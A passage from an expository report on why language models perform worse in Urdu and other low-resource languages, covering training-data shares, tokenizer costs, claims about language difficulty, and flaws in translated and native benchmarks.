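Cleaning creates further problems when developers design the rules around English. Suppose a filter discards pages whose "words" average more than ten letters, assuming they are computer output. This works in English, but Thai doesn't put spaces between words, so the same filter would throw out most good Thai pages. The FineWeb-2 team adjusted its filter thresholds for more than 1,000 languages, an approach *DCAD-2000* (2025) criticises as slow and expensive. *DCAD-2000* instead proposes comparing each page with others in the same language and dropping those that look abnormal. This avoids judging pages by English standards, but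 it would work badly in a collection like the Bosnian one, where the typical page is in the wrong language.

For *UrduLM*, Naqvi, Sajid and colleagues (2026) at Habib University in Karachi assembled 33 gigabytes of Urdu text, which they believe is one of the largest curated corpora in the language. About 59% came from Common Crawl, 10% from news websites and 3.9% from scanned books. The team converted the scans to text with optical character recognition (OCR) software, then corrected the errors by hand. This is slow work, and decades of handwritten Urdu newspapers would need at least as much of it.

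Another 16.7% was English web text that the team translated with Google's translation service because educational material is scarce in Urdu. This weakens the argument that a model picks up Urdu speakers' assumptions along with their language, since English speakers wrote this part of the corpus.

The team's cleaning rules also removed Latin letters, which is a sensible way to get rid of stray web code but deletes Roman Urdu and the English words that Urdu speakers mix into their sentences. A model trained only on the cleaned text would have learned more formal Urdu than people use in text messages.

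### Examples and human feedback

The imbalance may be larger in post-training. Developers can cheaply copy web pages that people have already written, but collections of requests with good replies, or of human choices between two replies, usually exist in a given language only if a developer has paid for them.

In Meta's report on Llama 3, the "multilingual" category made up 8% of the pretraining text, about 3% of the examples used to teach the model to follow requests, and about 5% of the comparisons in which people chose the better reply. Meta counted code and reasoning separately, so the shares are not strictly comparable. Meta tuned the model for seven languages besides English, including Hindi but not Urdu. More recent models may well be better balanced, but their developers don't publish such figures.

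Burkert and colleagues define their top tier partly by dedicated post-training and evaluation. They say every major AI company does this work for the ten languages in the tier, which do not include Urdu.

For other languages, developers mostly translate English examples or have a model write new ones. In *Alif*, Shafique, Mehreen and colleagues (2025) argue that translated data is often of low quality and lacks cultural nuance. For their own Urdu model they adapted self-instruct, a technique in which a language model gets a few sample tasks and writes many more, with answers. This is cheaper than hiring Urdu writers. Their model, built on the pretrained Llama 3.1, beat Meta's own post-trained version at Urdu tasks. But the quality of the examples is limited by the model that wrote them, which probably learned mostly from English.

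Human preferences are harder to replace. If a developer collects no comparisons in Urdu, the system that scores Urdu replies during training has to rely on what people liked in other languages. Those people may have preferred a friendly, first-name tone that would be rude to an older stranger in Urdu. How often this happens is unknown, because the companies do not say whose preferences they collect.

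### Why the gap persists

Languages with little text tend to stay short of it. Developers need text to build spell checkers, search engines and the language detectors that find more text. *DunbaaBERT* (2026) reports that Urdu still lacks a wide choice of openly available encoder models, which are small models used for jobs such as sorting documents. Without good tools, writing in a language is awkward and few people can find the result, so people have a reason to publish in another language, which leaves less text for building the next tool.

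People also have reasons to write in English that have nothing to do with software. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers but accounts for only 0.010% of Common Crawl pages, which Burkert and colleagues attribute to a Philippine internet that is largely in English. In Pakistan, someone publishing a legal opinion would have good reason to write it in English, the language of the courts, even with better Urdu keyboards.

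The commercial incentive to improve models' Urdu is also weak. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, a World Bank study by Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), found that internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT about eight times as often in May 2025 as those in lower-middle-income countries, a group that includes Pakistan. Fewer users mean less revenue to cover the cost of improving Urdu, and poor Urdu gives people less reason to use the models. Language is only one cause of low use. The study also lists expensive mobile data, a lack of digital skills and a shortage of computing power, which would hold back use in Pakistan even if the models' Urdu were perfect.

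Investment can break this loop. AI companies have invested in Korean because Korea is a rich market, although the language has fewer pages in Common Crawl than Czech. Japanese made up about 4% of the web when the Japanese developers raised it to between 21% and 36% of a model's text. Urdu has more speakers than Japanese and Korean combined, but they have much less money to spend on software.

### Does the share predict anything?

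There is good evidence that models can partly make up for missing text in a language, which would make these counts matter less. Llama 3 did well on the Urdu grammar test by Adeeba and colleagues after training on very little Urdu. Takase and Honda report that Google's Gemma 3 scored 84.4% in Swahili and 75.6% in Japanese on school arithmetic problems translated from English, though the web has far more Japanese than Swahili. Better selection of training text also helps, since good pages are more useful for training than spam such as casino advertisements. On this view, a language's share of the web is a poor guide to how well a model will handle it.

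The best evidence on the other side comes from Burkert and colleagues, who had more than fifty models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and had other models judge how much of the meaning survived. Translation quality correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, which accounts for about three-quarters of the variation between languages. Because the relationship is logarithmic, a rise from 0.01% of pages to 0.1% goes with about the same improvement as a rise from 1% to 10%, so a language with few pages gains the most from each extra one.

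A correlation of 0.86 is hard to reconcile with the claim that a language's share of the text hardly matters, but it doesn't prove that text is the cause. Languages with many web pages also tend to have rich speakers, more post-training and, in many cases, a vocabulary and grammar closer to English. Burkert and colleagues also found that the penalty for low-resource languages is shrinking with each generation of models, even though the amount of text in languages such as Dzongkha has not suddenly grown.

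The two sets of results are consistent if the effect of training text in a language depends on the task. Arithmetic is the same in every language, so a model can learn it in English and needs only enough Swahili to understand the question. Translation depends on the words and idioms of the language. Local knowledge may depend even more on text in the language. In Takase and Honda's experiments, scores on Japanese culture rose with the amount of training on Japanese. If Urdu works the same way, a model should be better at helping a Karachi pupil with algebra homework than with questions on Urdu poetry. Pakistani history is probably somewhere in between, since Pakistanis write a good deal of it in English.

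## Whether some languages are harder for models: scripts, tokens and grammar

A shortage of text explains part of the gap in how well models handle different languages. The rest may arise because some languages are harder to learn from text, or because the software suits English better. Much of the evidence concerns the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens before it reaches the model.

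### How a tokenizer learns its vocabulary

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the encoding that most of the web uses, a plain Latin letter takes one byte, an Urdu letter two, and a Hindi or Chinese character three. "Petrol pump", a phrase Urdu borrowed from English, takes 11 bytes, one for each of its ten letters and one for the space. The Urdu spelling, پٹرول پمپ, has eight letters but takes 17 bytes, two for each letter and one for the space. The letter پ (*p*) is stored as 217 followed by 190.

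A model could use single bytes as its tokens, but even short texts would then be very long sequences. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding instead. The software starts with a vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes, takes a large sample of text, and repeats three steps:

1. Count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs.
2. Add the commonest pair to the vocabulary as a new token.
3. Replace that pair with the new token throughout the sample.

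The tokenizer stops learning merges when its vocabulary reaches a size the developer has chosen, which was 200,019 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4o. After that the vocabulary is fixed, and the tokenizer applies the same merges, in the same order, to whatever a user types.

Suppose the sample contains "petrol pump" nine times and پٹرول پمپ once, and the software never merges across a space. Every pair of neighbouring letters in the English words occurs nine times. The most common pair in the Urdu is the bytes 217 and 190, which together encode پ and occur three times. The first eight merges are therefore all in the English words, and they turn "petrol" and "pump" into single tokens. The ninth makes پ a token. The tenth joins پ to the byte 217, which begins both of the letters that follow it, ٹ and م, so the new token is one and a half letters long.

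| Merges learned | Tokens in "petrol pump" | Tokens in پٹرول پمپ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 17 |
| 8 | 3 | 17 |
| 9 | 3 | 14 |
| 10 | 3 | 12 |
| 19 | 3 | 3 |

If the developer stops at ten merges, the Urdu phrase takes four times as many tokens as the English one. English needs fewer tokens because it supplied most of the sample, not because the algorithm contains any rule about English. A balanced sample would not completely remove the difference, since the Urdu phrase needs eleven merges to reach three tokens and the English phrase needs eight.

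Real vocabularies show the same effect. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) reports that the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, split the common Arabic word for "why" into separate letters but had a single token for "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", probably a scrap of code from an online shop.

Tokenizers also use rules to split text into words before merging starts, and these rules can work badly for some scripts. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) point out in *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* that GPT-2's rule does not count the vowel signs of Hindi and other Indian scripts as letters, so it breaks words apart at them.

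Urdu has a different problem with word boundaries. Its letters change shape when they join, and writers use spaces partly to keep the right shapes, so a space may appear inside a word or be missing between two words. *A Scalable Framework for Automated NER Annotation Correction in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives an example of an Urdu sentence that takes 21 tokens in an existing dataset and 17 once its spacing is corrected. Karachi is one of the affected words.

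### Token counts since 2023

Researchers compare languages by counting the tokens in translations of the same text. Petrov and colleagues used FLORES-200, a set of about 2,000 Wikipedia sentences that people translated into 200 languages. With the tokenizer that OpenAI used for GPT-4, the Italian text took 1.6 times as many tokens as the English, the Arabic text 3.0 times as many, and the text in Shan, a language of Myanmar, 15 times as many.

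The Urdu sentences took 4.39 times as many tokens as the English ones, although they had almost the same number of characters (0.99 times as many). They took up 1.76 times as many bytes because UTF-8 uses two bytes for an Urdu letter and one for an English letter. The remaining factor of about 2.5 arose because the tokenizer's vocabulary had few long tokens for Urdu.

Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, found that languages such as Telugu and Georgian needed up to five times as many tokens as English for the same text. They also tested how this affected ChatGPT's answers. In most languages, ChatGPT did better when the request included a few worked examples, but its input and output together could not exceed 4,096 tokens at the time. Most requests to summarise a news article in Telugu or Amharic had no room for even one example.

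Newer tokenizers are much better. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) repeated the measurement on FLORES-200 with nine tokenizers. The table shows how many tokens each tokenizer needs for content that takes one token in English. Sindhi, like Urdu, is in Perso-Arabic script here.

| Tokenizer | Urdu | Sindhi | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 4.36 | 3.98 | 4.78 |
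| Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) | 3.16 | 2.84 | 4.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.37 | 2.89 | 2.81 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.76 | 2.50 | 1.79 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 1.66 | 1.71 | 1.57 |
| Sarvam-30B (India) | 1.53 | 2.02 | 1.31 |
| Sarvam-1 (India) | 7.41 | 6.74 | 1.14 |

Urdu needs 336% more tokens than English with GPT-4's tokenizer and 66% more with GPT-4o's, which GPT-5 also uses. But even with the newer tokenizer, Odia, an official language of India, still needs five times as many tokens as English, and Santali in its own script needs 13.7 times as many, slightly more than with GPT-4's.

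The last row of the table is the most useful for separating the effect of the language from that of the design. Sarvam-1, which Sarvam AI built for Indian languages, needs only 14% more tokens for Hindi than for English, but more than seven times as many for Urdu, which shares its grammar with Hindi and is also spoken in India. A difference that large between such similar languages must come mostly from how the tokenizer handles the script. GPT-4's tokenizer needed fewer tokens for Urdu than for Hindi, probably because a Hindi character takes three bytes and an Urdu letter two.

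A tokenizer made for one language written in Perso-Arabic script can use far fewer tokens per word than a general-purpose one. *A Corpus-Driven SentencePiece Unigram Tokenizer for Sindhi* (2026) reports 1.17 tokens per Sindhi word on one test set, compared with 2.95 for Meta's Llama 3.2.

Anthropic does not publish Claude's tokenizer, but its service lets developers count the tokens in a text. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) used this to count Claude's tokens for translated news in English, French and Chinese, and compared the counts with those from six public tokenizers. French needed 1.45 times as many tokens as English with Claude, and between 1.31 and 1.58 times as many across all seven tokenizers. Arabic needed between 1.30 and 1.73 times as many as English on the six public tokenizers. These ratios compare languages within one tokenizer, so they don't show which company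 is cheaper. Claude's tokenizer split the English text into 84,000 tokens, while the others split it into 52,000 to 54,000.

Writing Urdu in Latin letters, known as Roman Urdu, used to avoid most of the extra tokens that Urdu script needs. Arimbur and colleagues compared Wikipedia passages in Urdu script with versions that native speakers had typed in Latin letters. The Roman version took about half as many tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer, but 10% more with GPT-4o's. The passages were formal and carefully typed, so the result may differ for text messages, where spelling is looser.

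### What the extra tokens cost

Companies that sell access to models charge developers by the token. Arimbur and colleagues estimated the monthly bill for an imaginary customer-support chatbot that handles 100,000 chats. At November 2026 prices, running it on GPT-4o would cost about 56,600 Indian rupees ($600) in English and 94,000 rupees ($1,000) in Urdu. On a cheap DeepSeek model, it would cost $72 in English and $171 in Urdu. Switching the Urdu chatbot from GPT-4o to DeepSeek would therefore save more than switching it to English. The estimate assumes that every part of a chat grows by the same ratio, but chatbots usually also have a fixed set of instructions, and the gap would be smaller if these were in English.

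In long conversations, the cost gap between languages can be larger than the gap in token counts. Software often resends the whole conversation to the model at every turn, so the total cost grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and $4 once the input passes 200,000 tokens. Serval simulated a long task in which French needed 1.41 times as many tokens as English. The French version reached the higher price at turn 29 and the English version at turn 41. Between those turns, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one.

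Extra tokens also use up a model's input limit. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, a limit of 128,000 tokens holds only as much Urdu as 77,000 tokens of English. This matters less than it did in 2023, because limits are now many times larger than 4,096 tokens, but it still affects people asking about long contracts. Processing takes longer too. Petrov and colleagues tested one older model and found that the time grew in proportion to the number of tokens, and that Shan took almost twice as long as English.

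The same amount of training data also holds less content in some languages than in others. *A Bit of a Problem* (Arnett, Chang and Bergen, 2024) defines a language's byte premium as the number of bytes it needs for some content, divided by the number English needs for the same content. Georgian has a byte premium of 4.34, so a gigabyte of Georgian holds only as much as 230 megabytes of English. At the ratio of 1.76 that Petrov and colleagues measured for Urdu, the 33 gigabytes of text behind *UrduLM* hold about as much as 19 gigabytes of English. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, a billion tokens of Urdu likewise hold only about 60% as much content as a billion tokens of English.

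The evidence doesn't show that a tokenizer with fewer tokens per word produces a better model. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) examined 159 models in nine languages. In one group of 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers, average scores varied by 4.5 percentage points, so the choice of tokenizer matters. But none of the 27 existing measures of tokenizer quality tested, including tokens per word, consistently predicted which models would do better. We can therefore infer a lot about users' bills from Urdu's ratio of 1.66, but little about the quality of the answers they get.

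It is also uncertain whether byte premiums explain differences in model quality. Arnett and colleagues found that adjusting the amount of training text for byte premiums improved predictions of how well models did in each language, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.13).

### Are some languages harder to learn?

Models may perform poorly in a language partly because its grammar makes text hard to predict. Bender suspected early on that having many word forms caused trouble for programs that count words. Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* They trained a separate small model for each of 21 European languages on the same European Parliament speeches, so every model had to predict the same content in translation.

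The usual loss per character would have been misleading, because spelling differs. German writes *tsch* for a sound that Czech writes *č*, and the extra letters are easy to guess, which lowers the average. Cotterell and colleagues therefore divided by the length of the English version:

D = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability the model gave to each character c in the tested language, and n is the number of characters in the English version of the same text, counting the end of each sentence as one character. A higher D means the content was harder to predict.

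English was among the easiest, with a score of 0.85, while Finnish scored 1.05. Difficulty rose with the number of grammatical forms in a language, from 6 categories in English to 198 in Finnish, with a rank correlation of 0.59. The researchers then replaced each word with its dictionary form, so that "houses" became "house" in English, and the correlation disappeared. In this version Finnish, at 0.79, was easier than English, at 0.83. The difficulty in this experiment therefore came from the endings. Cotterell and colleagues left open whether the endings carry extra information, which no model could predict, or whether their models were bad at predicting them.

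Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, extended the test to 69 languages from 13 families, using translations of the Bible, and could not reproduce the earlier finding that languages with more inflection are harder to model. Much simpler statistics, such as the number of distinct words in the text, explained the differences better. This weakens the evidence that inflection makes a language harder to model but does not rule it out, because a language with many endings also has many distinct words.

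The other explanation is that the difficulty comes from how developers build models. Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) review the research on this question in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* and conclude that the gaps between languages often shrink when researchers equalise how the tokenizer cuts words, how many bytes the script needs, and how much content the model trains on.

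A tokenizer that splits words badly could make a language appear hard for models. For example, the Turkish word *evlerimde* ("in my houses") consists of *ev* ("house"), *-ler*, *-im* and *-de*. A tokenizer that split the word into those parts would let a model use what it had learned about *ev* from other words, but one that split it into *evl*, *eri* and *mde* would leave the model to learn the connection from scattered fragments.

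Actual tokenizers are closer to the second kind. Arimbur and colleagues checked where tokenizers cut Hindi words against a reference list of meaningful word parts. Only 20% of the cuts made by GPT-4o's tokenizer fell between two parts, compared with 34% for Sarvam-30B's, the best tokenizer tested. Cutting after every letter would have put 14% of cuts between parts.

Shani and colleagues cite several studies in which splitting words into more meaningful tokens reduced the gap between languages. Lopardo and colleagues list others that found no benefit, so the value of this approach is still disputed. Shani and colleagues also note that children learn whatever language is spoken around them, and that no language is harder overall. That is weaker evidence about models, because children learn from speech and the world, while these models learn from text.

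Treating languages equally may also not remove every difference between them. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* reports on about 7,000 tokenizers covering 97 languages, each trained on a single language so that no other language had to compete with English for vocabulary. The researchers controlled for the amount of text, vocabulary size and content, but the number of tokens needed for the same content still varied widely between languages. In 2023, Ahia and colleagues similarly found that, with a small vocabulary, token sequences stayed short for Latin and Korean text but not for most other scripts.

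These results show that byte-pair encoding compresses some languages better than others even under fair conditions. A different algorithm or encoding might rank the languages differently, so the results don't establish that any language is hard in itself. For Urdu, the comparison with Hindi suggests that the script and how it is handled affect token counts more than the grammar does.

### Languages competing for the same model

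A multilingual model can also do worse in one language because it has to learn others. The languages share parameters, so an adjustment that improves a prediction in Polish may worsen one in Urdu. Researchers call this interference, or the "curse of multilinguality". A larger model has more capacity to represent the languages separately.

In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), Chang, Arnett and colleagues trained more than 8,000 small multilingual models to measure the effect of multilingual training across 252 languages. They trained each model on text in a target language and ten others. The researchers then worked out how much text in the target language alone would have given the same result.

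Adding a billion tokens from ten similar languages helped a language with only a million tokens of its own about as much as 22% more of its own text would have. For a language that already had a billion tokens, the same addition did as much harm as losing 63% of its text. Every model used the same tokenizer for the target language, so differences in tokenization cannot explain the losses. Sharing a model thus helps languages with very little text the most, and becomes harmful as their own text grows.

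These models had at most 45 million parameters, so they had very little capacity. Longpre and colleagues later found mostly negative transfer scores, which suggests that interference continues in models of 2 billion parameters. However, their results also suggest that developers can avoid most of it by using a larger model and more text.

### What equal conditions leave out

Experiments that equalise conditions are good at separating causes, but the models they use are not commercial products. Such experiments are also hard to set up for languages with little text. Lopardo and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters in several languages and adjusted the amount of text for each language's byte premium. Their source had only about 24% of the text they needed for Urdu, so they repeated it three or four times. The source had less than 5% of what they needed for Amharic, and they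 did not train that model. Repeating text is not equivalent to adding new text, so the Urdu model was still at a disadvantage.

Serval trained small tokenizers on English and French text in varying proportions. With no French in the training text, French needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English. With 25% French, it needed 1.17 times as many, and adding more brought little further improvement. All seven widely used tokenizers that Serval measured have a higher ratio than 1.17, although most have vocabularies several times larger. Serval's experiment can't show why, because commercial tokenizers have to cover many languages and computer code in one vocabulary, and the companies keep their training text private. Similarly, a finding that Urdu would do nearly as well as English under equal conditions does not show how far Claude or Gemini is from those conditions.

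Byte-pair encoding can be applied to any language, because text in every script can be converted to bytes. A tokenizer can therefore encode a language missing from the sample it was trained on, even if only one byte at a time. But a developer has to choose the sample, the vocabulary size and the rule for splitting text into words, and those choices favour some languages over others.

Arimbur and colleagues tried to build a tokenizer that needs fewer tokens than GPT-4o's with a vocabulary of the same size. One version needed 21% fewer tokens in Urdu and 6% fewer in English, though they have not yet evaluated a model that uses it. In a later version, they added text from 44 languages that still needed more tokens than with GPT-4o's tokenizer. As a result, 33 more languages needed fewer tokens than with GPT-4o's, but eight that had previously needed fewer, including Greek, Korean and Polish,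 now needed more.

Because the vocabulary has a fixed size, a token for one language takes the place of a token for another. Many English tokens could be replaced without making English text much longer. Petrov and colleagues calculated that with only a third of GPT-4's vocabulary, English text would become 10% longer when tokenized.

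## How the performance gap between languages is measured

Researchers usually measure how much worse a model performs in one language than in another by translating an English benchmark and comparing the model's accuracy on the two versions. A common choice is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a 2020 collection of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and US history. Because the questions are the same in every language, a lower score in Swahili than in English suggests that the model is worse at Swahili.

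### School maths in eleven languages

Takase and Honda use the term "language-agnostic benchmark" for a test of skills that should not depend on language, such as solving maths problems. One such benchmark, MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math), consists of 250 English word problems and their translations into ten other languages. In May 2026 they published scores for several openly available models. Each prompt included six solved problems before the new one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

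| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.2 | 95.6 | 96.0 |
| Spanish | 86.4 | 91.6 | 92.4 |
| Chinese | 80.8 | 89.6 | 84.8 |
| Thai | 69.2 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| German | 71.2 | 88.0 | 86.8 |
| Russian | 72.8 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Telugu | 58.0 | 84.0 | 82.8 |
| Bengali | 82.4 | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| French | 64.4 | 82.4 | 80.4 |
| Japanese | 76.0 | 77.6 | 75.6 |
| Swahili | 56.8 | 74.4 | 84.4 |

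Alibaba's Qwen3 got 11 of the 250 English problems wrong and 64 of the Swahili ones. Google's Gemma 3 got 39 wrong in Swahili. Averaged over all eleven languages, the two models score almost the same, at 85.6% and 85.7%, so the averages don't show the ten-point difference in Swahili. Both models are small by 2026 standards, with about 30 billion parameters each.

The label "language-agnostic" fits the answers better than the questions, because the problems were written in English. For example, a problem might ask how much money a child has in four quarters and three dimes. The answer is $1.30 in every language, but only a reader who knows American coins can work it out. Someone writing problems in Karachi might instead price a plot of land in lakhs (hundreds of thousands) of rupees, and a test translated from English would not detect a model that misunderstands lakhs. Takase and Honda doubt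 that such benchmarks are independent of language. The effect of writing the problems in English is probably small for school arithmetic and larger for subjects such as law.

### The newest scores from a leading developer

The gap is much narrower in the strongest models. Anthropic publishes Claude's results in fourteen languages besides English on Global-MMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages that *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) introduced. Each figure is a percentage of the same model's English score. The table compares some of them with figures for two 2025 models from an earlier version of Anthropic's page. Haiku is Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line of models.

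| | Haiku 4.5 (2025) | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 4.1 (2025) | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 96.4 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 99.8 |
| Hindi | 92.4 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 99.4 |
| Bengali | 90.4 | 95.4 | 95.7 | 99.2 |
| Swahili | 78.3 | 94.0 | 89.8 | 99.2 |
| Yoruba | 52.7 | 87.0 | 80.3 | 98.5 |

Fable 5.2 is within 1% of its English score in thirteen of the fourteen languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. The exception is Yoruba, where the gap is larger. The cheaper models still have a clear gap, and Haiku 5.5 is 6% below its English score even in Swahili.

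The older figures come from a different set of translations, which professional translators made and OpenAI released. But Singh and colleagues took their Swahili and Yoruba questions from that set, so easier questions are unlikely to explain the improvement in those two languages. The newer models answered at their highest effort setting, which lets them reason at length, and this may account for part of the improvement.

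A score relative to English also makes the gap look smaller than it would feel to a user. If Fable 5.2 answered 95% of the English questions correctly, its relative score of 98.5% in Yoruba would mean 93.6% correct, or 64 mistakes per thousand questions compared with 50 in English. Anthropic also leaves out questions that its safety filters blocked or that the model did not answer. These are at most 1.7% of the questions for any score, but the Yoruba gap is no larger.

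Anthropic first covered multilingual performance in the system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 gives only averages, which are 94.0% across the 42 languages of Global-MMLU and 93.0% on MILU, a test of culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English. An average can hide a low score in one language, since a model that scored 94.5% in 41 of the Global-MMLU languages and 73.5% in the last would also average 94.0%. Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averages 93.2% in Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*, an independent test on a smaller version of Global-MMLU, but that average does not show its score in Yoruba.

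Neither Global-MMLU nor MILU includes Urdu, so anyone who wants a comparable figure for it needs a separate test, such as UrduMMLU.

### Grammar in 113 languages

Developers' tables cover few languages, but academic studies together cover many more. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on how well language models handle grammar. Excluding the standard English benchmark, it reports 1,557 accuracy scores from 76 studies, covering 113 languages.

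These scores aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different sentences, tested different points of grammar and chose different models. Graichen and colleagues therefore fitted a regression, a formula that estimates how much each factor contributes while holding the others constant. In simplified form, it is:

accuracy = baseline + 0.065 × class + adjustments for the point of grammar, the type of model, the individual model and the study

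A language's class is its position in the 2020 classification by Joshi and colleagues, which puts Urdu in class 3, Hindi in class 4 and English in class 5. Each step up is associated with about 7 points more accuracy. By this estimate, a typical model would score about 7 points higher on Hindi grammar than on Urdu grammar, and about 13 points higher on English grammar than on Urdu.

Like the link between web text and translation quality, this is a correlation, so training text may not be the cause. Languages in higher classes may also have better tests. If a researcher with few Urdu resources marks a correct sentence as wrong, a model that answers correctly loses a point. The regression adjusts for differences between studies, but not for differences in quality between the English and Urdu sentences within a study.

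The estimate is also based mostly on old models. The review searched for articles up to July 2025, but 58% of its results come from Google's BERT, released in 2018, and its variants. Llama 3 already scores 94.73% on the Urdu grammar test, which leaves only about 5 points to gain, so moving Urdu up a class could not add 7 points.

### Errors that exaggerate the gap

Some MGSM scores are hard to explain by how well the models know the languages. Qwen2.5 scored 86.4% in Spanish and 82.4% in Bengali but only 64.4% in French, even though French is closely related to Spanish and has far more text on the web than Bengali. The low French score more likely comes from a problem with the French version of the test, such as mistranslated questions or software that misreads the comma French uses as a decimal point.

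Translation errors are common enough to affect test scores. Singh and colleagues translated MMLU with Google Translate, then asked professionals and volunteers to check samples in fifteen languages. The checkers edited 36.9% of the questions they reviewed. Many of these edits may only have made the wording more natural, but a wrong word can leave a question with no correct answer, so the model loses a mark for reasons unrelated to its ability.

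Global-MMLU uses only machine-translated questions for sixteen of its languages, including Hausa, Igbo, Nepali and Somali. A low Igbo score therefore reflects both the model's weakness in Igbo and Google Translate's. Machine translation is worst for the languages with the least text, so translation errors probably exaggerate the gap most in the languages where people most want to measure it.

The software that reads the answers can cause errors too. Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *INCLUDE*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions in 44 languages. They gave it five solved examples to show that it should reply with only the answer. In some languages it explained its reasoning first, and a 50-token limit cut it off before it reached the answer. Raising the limit to 512 tokens improved the average score by 3.1 points, but the gains were 17.2 points in Uzbek, 13.1 in Armenian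 and 12.9 in Malayalam. A researcher who kept the short limit would have reported a large Uzbek gap that was mostly an artefact. A token limit is also tighter in languages that need more tokens for the same content.

The language of the instructions also affects scores. Aya-expanse-32B, an open multilingual model, scored 52.4% with instructions in the question's language and 56.6% with instructions in English. Romanou and colleagues found that the choice mostly affects whether a model follows the answer format and has little effect on its regional knowledge.

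### Errors that hide the gap

A translated test can also make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a question is about the powers of the US Senate. A model trained on many English texts about the Senate can answer in Urdu as long as it can interpret the question, so its Urdu score will be close to its English one. But an Urdu speaker in Lahore is more likely to ask about the Senate of Pakistan, and the test does not measure whether the model can answer those questions.

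Singh and colleagues measured how common culturally sensitive questions are in MMLU. They drew 50 questions from each of its 57 subjects, 2,850 in all, and had at least three people judge each one. They counted a question as culturally sensitive if at least half of its judges said that answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect of English. By this measure, 792 questions, or 28%, were culturally sensitive. The share was 68% in the humanities and about 3% in science and mathematics. Every sampled question in the subject "Moral Scenarios" was culturally sensitive, because the instructions are to judge by moral standards in the US.

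The sensitive questions were mostly about the West. Of those that needed knowledge of a region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. Of those that needed knowledge of a culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture and 4% South Asian culture.

Singh and colleagues then compared fourteen models on the two kinds of question. On the human-translated data, the models did better on the culturally sensitive questions, but those come mostly from the humanities and social sciences, which the models found easier than medicine and science. On a smaller set with equal numbers of each kind, the models did worse on the sensitive questions.

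Scores also varied slightly more between languages on the culturally sensitive questions. Among languages with plenty of data, the standard deviation was 3.9 points on the sensitive questions and 3.2 on the rest. Among languages with little data, it was 6.8 and 6.4. The spread therefore depended much more on how much data the languages had than on whether the questions were culturally sensitive.

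The choice of questions can change which model ranks higher. Compared with their ranking on the whole sample, the fourteen models moved by a total of 7.3 places per language on the culturally sensitive questions and 3.7 places on the others. Some of this difference arises because the other questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the overall ranking.

Reporting the two groups separately, as Singh and colleagues recommend, makes it easier to see whether a model understands a language. It adds no questions about Pakistani law, though, so a model could do equally well on both groups and still be of little use to a lawyer in Karachi.

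### Tests written in the language itself

A native benchmark, written from the start in the language it tests, can include questions about local matters. Romanou and colleagues built one with 197,243 multiple-choice questions from 1,926 exams in 52 countries. About 60% of the questions were newly collected, and the rest came from existing datasets. The exams include university entrance papers, medical and legal licensing exams, and driving tests. About a third of the questions, such as those on physics, should have the same answer everywhere. The answers to the rest may depend on where the person asking lives.

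One study tested models on a sample of 22,635 questions, with no more than 550 per language. GPT-4o scored highest, at about 77%. Its scores varied within languages as well as between them. In Greek, it averaged 71.3% but got only 54.1% on medical licensing questions. In Persian, it scored 43.2% on professional certification exams but more than 66% on geography and sociology. The models tested are now two years old, and current ones would probably do much better.

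Romanou and colleagues also compared languages by whether a model's developers had reported training on them. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 51.7% in languages that were missing from its reported training data but shared a script with an included language. Models did badly when the script was also missing, often scoring below random guessing, which suggests that they failed to answer in the right format.

A serious drawback of comparing languages this way is that the exams differ in difficulty. Persian certification exams may be harder than Greek ones. Even within a language, a low score on local questions does not prove poor local knowledge, because the subject also affects scores. Mathematics and chemistry had the lowest averages in the study, though they depend least on the region.

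History exams allow a fairer comparison, because many countries test students on both world and national history. In every language with both kinds of exam except Telugu, GPT-4o did better on world history. Its command of the language should be the same in both, so the difference suggests weaker local knowledge. But national history exams may also require finer detail, in which case local students would find them harder too.

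Researchers need both translated and native benchmarks. Translated benchmarks use the same questions in every language, but too few of those questions are about the countries where most users live. Native benchmarks cover those countries, but their difficulty cannot be held constant across languages.

### Web searches in Korean

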